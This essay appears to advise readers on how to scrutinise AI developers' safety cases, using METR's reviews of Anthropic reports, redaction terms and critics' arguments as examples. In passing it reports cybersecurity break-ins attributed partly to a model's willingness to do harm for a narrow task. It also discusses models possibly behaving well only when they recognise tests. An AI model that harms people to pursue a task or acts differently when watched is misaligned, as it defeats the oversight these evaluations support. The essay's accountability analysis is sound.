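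Losing the veto matters less if the developer can redact all the evidence. In its November publications, METR said that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an evaluator inside the company learns. Anthropic used this right to make its November cuts. However, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without this disclosure, readers might have mistaken a conclusion whose support had mostly been redacted for one that never had much support.

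OpenAI's terms are broadly similar. Its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, can publish independently on an agreed range of subjects. A delay could do as much harm as a redaction if it moved a warning from the week before a release to the month after, so readers should check when the assessors finished as well as when they published.

METR obtained stronger terms for its report on the AI agents that four companies use internally. The companies had no right to approve its industry-wide findings. A reviewer that combines evidence from several companies may be able to reveal more, because it can do so without making any one company's secrets recognisable.

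Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

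Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, but an AI developer can end an evaluator's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to own shares in the company or depend on it, but does not protect their access. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are a reason to discount METR's agreement more than its criticism, since a friendly reviewer has little reason to invent faults.

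### What to check for each motive

A reader who suspects a particular motive can use that suspicion to decide what to check first, and the check is worth making even if the reader is wrong about the motive.

If a developer says it publishes to be accountable, readers should check what the document leaves out. For the pilot, METR considered whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions outweighed the public interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Readers without the full text can at least check whether a reviewer has said if the redactions affected its disagreements.

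The pilot also shows how a developer can redact something without hiding that it exists. METR thought the public should know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. The final version left out the estimate Anthropic had given METR on this point, but showed that it existed. Anthropic also marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this.

Readers can't tell from a report alone whether incidents are missing from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an internal search found three break-ins but missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. When a developer reports that it found no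 problems, a reader should therefore ask how many records it searched, how it chose them and whether anyone outside the company saw them.

A practice that works for one careful company may be inadequate as a rule for everyone. If all developers relied on small staff surveys to show that their models could not automate research, as Anthropic partly did in February, none of them would have good evidence. Reassuring results from stealth tests may also not last, because developers are trying to make models more useful by making them better at understanding their situation. A standard that required such tests would need to set an expiry date for the results.

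Readers should also add up the risk across developers, because a format in which each company assesses only itself doesn't show the total. Suppose ten developers each ran a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each might call its own risk low, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

It is often hard to tell what adopting a company's practice would mean. Cotra points out that developers do not yet make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. A document meant as a model for others should at least contain claims precise enough that outsiders could tell if a rival failed to meet them.

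**Legibility.** When a developer wants customers, investors or officials to understand its position, readers should compare the summary with the body. The difference may be small, such as a missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no", or important, such as the doubt about research speed that Brinsa reports appeared only in the private version of the August report.

A summary can also hide how the parts of an argument fit together. In the August report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It gives two arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, these four weaker arguments can support the stronger claim, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

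Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument cuts those odds by a factor of three. If the four arguments are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 1%. If they all depend on a single assumption and so count as one argument, it falls only to 25%. Some of Anthropic's four arguments probably overlap. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones would both be less reassuring if models behave well because they recognise tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

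To check whether a safety case is meant to influence law, a reader can compare it with what the company asked lawmakers for. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to conflict with its stated aims, and Amodei replied at length. According to Mowshowitz, the list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

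Readers can also check whether a company wants the law to require the safeguards its risk report depends on. Anthropic's August report relies heavily on monitoring how its own staff use the models. Calvin objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Readers can test that claim if the company publishes the amendments it proposed.

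If a developer publishes safety cases to discipline itself, readers should check what it changed afterwards and why. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to test whether its models could tell a test from real use. METR raised the same problem in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation in August. The problem is hard, so its persistence does not prove neglect, but Anthropic should explain in its next report what it has tried since.

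The evidence on research speed is more encouraging. In February, METR asked Anthropic to report earlier signs of progress than its survey could provide. By August, Anthropic had indicators of how much AI was speeding up its work, though METR's advice may not have been the reason.

Changes made after an accident are weaker evidence that writing a safety case makes a company more careful. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. These steps were expensive, but the incidents explain them better than any risk report does. A safeguard that a company added because it could not defend a claim in a draft would be better evidence.

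### How much checking is enough?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used three factors to judge how rigorous it needed to be: how severe the harm could be, how widely the system would be in a position to cause it, and how easily people could regain control. Car makers use a similar method to decide how carefully to engineer a part. Readers can use the same three factors to decide how much evidence to demand.

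A reader might reasonably rely on the developer's summary and a reviewer's short verdict when a model can do little without a person's approval. But if the model can change its developer's code or safety systems, people with internal access should complete a review before the company relies on it, and the company should not be able to suppress their findings. The reader should then check the verdict on the argument as well as the rating, because a company may reuse the argument for a more capable model.

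The depth of METR's reviews of the August report did not match Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic had increased its estimate of the risk from misalignment, but METR gave the misalignment section the lightweight review, under terms that let the company veto it. METR's embedded staff have enough access to examine the next misalignment section much more closely.
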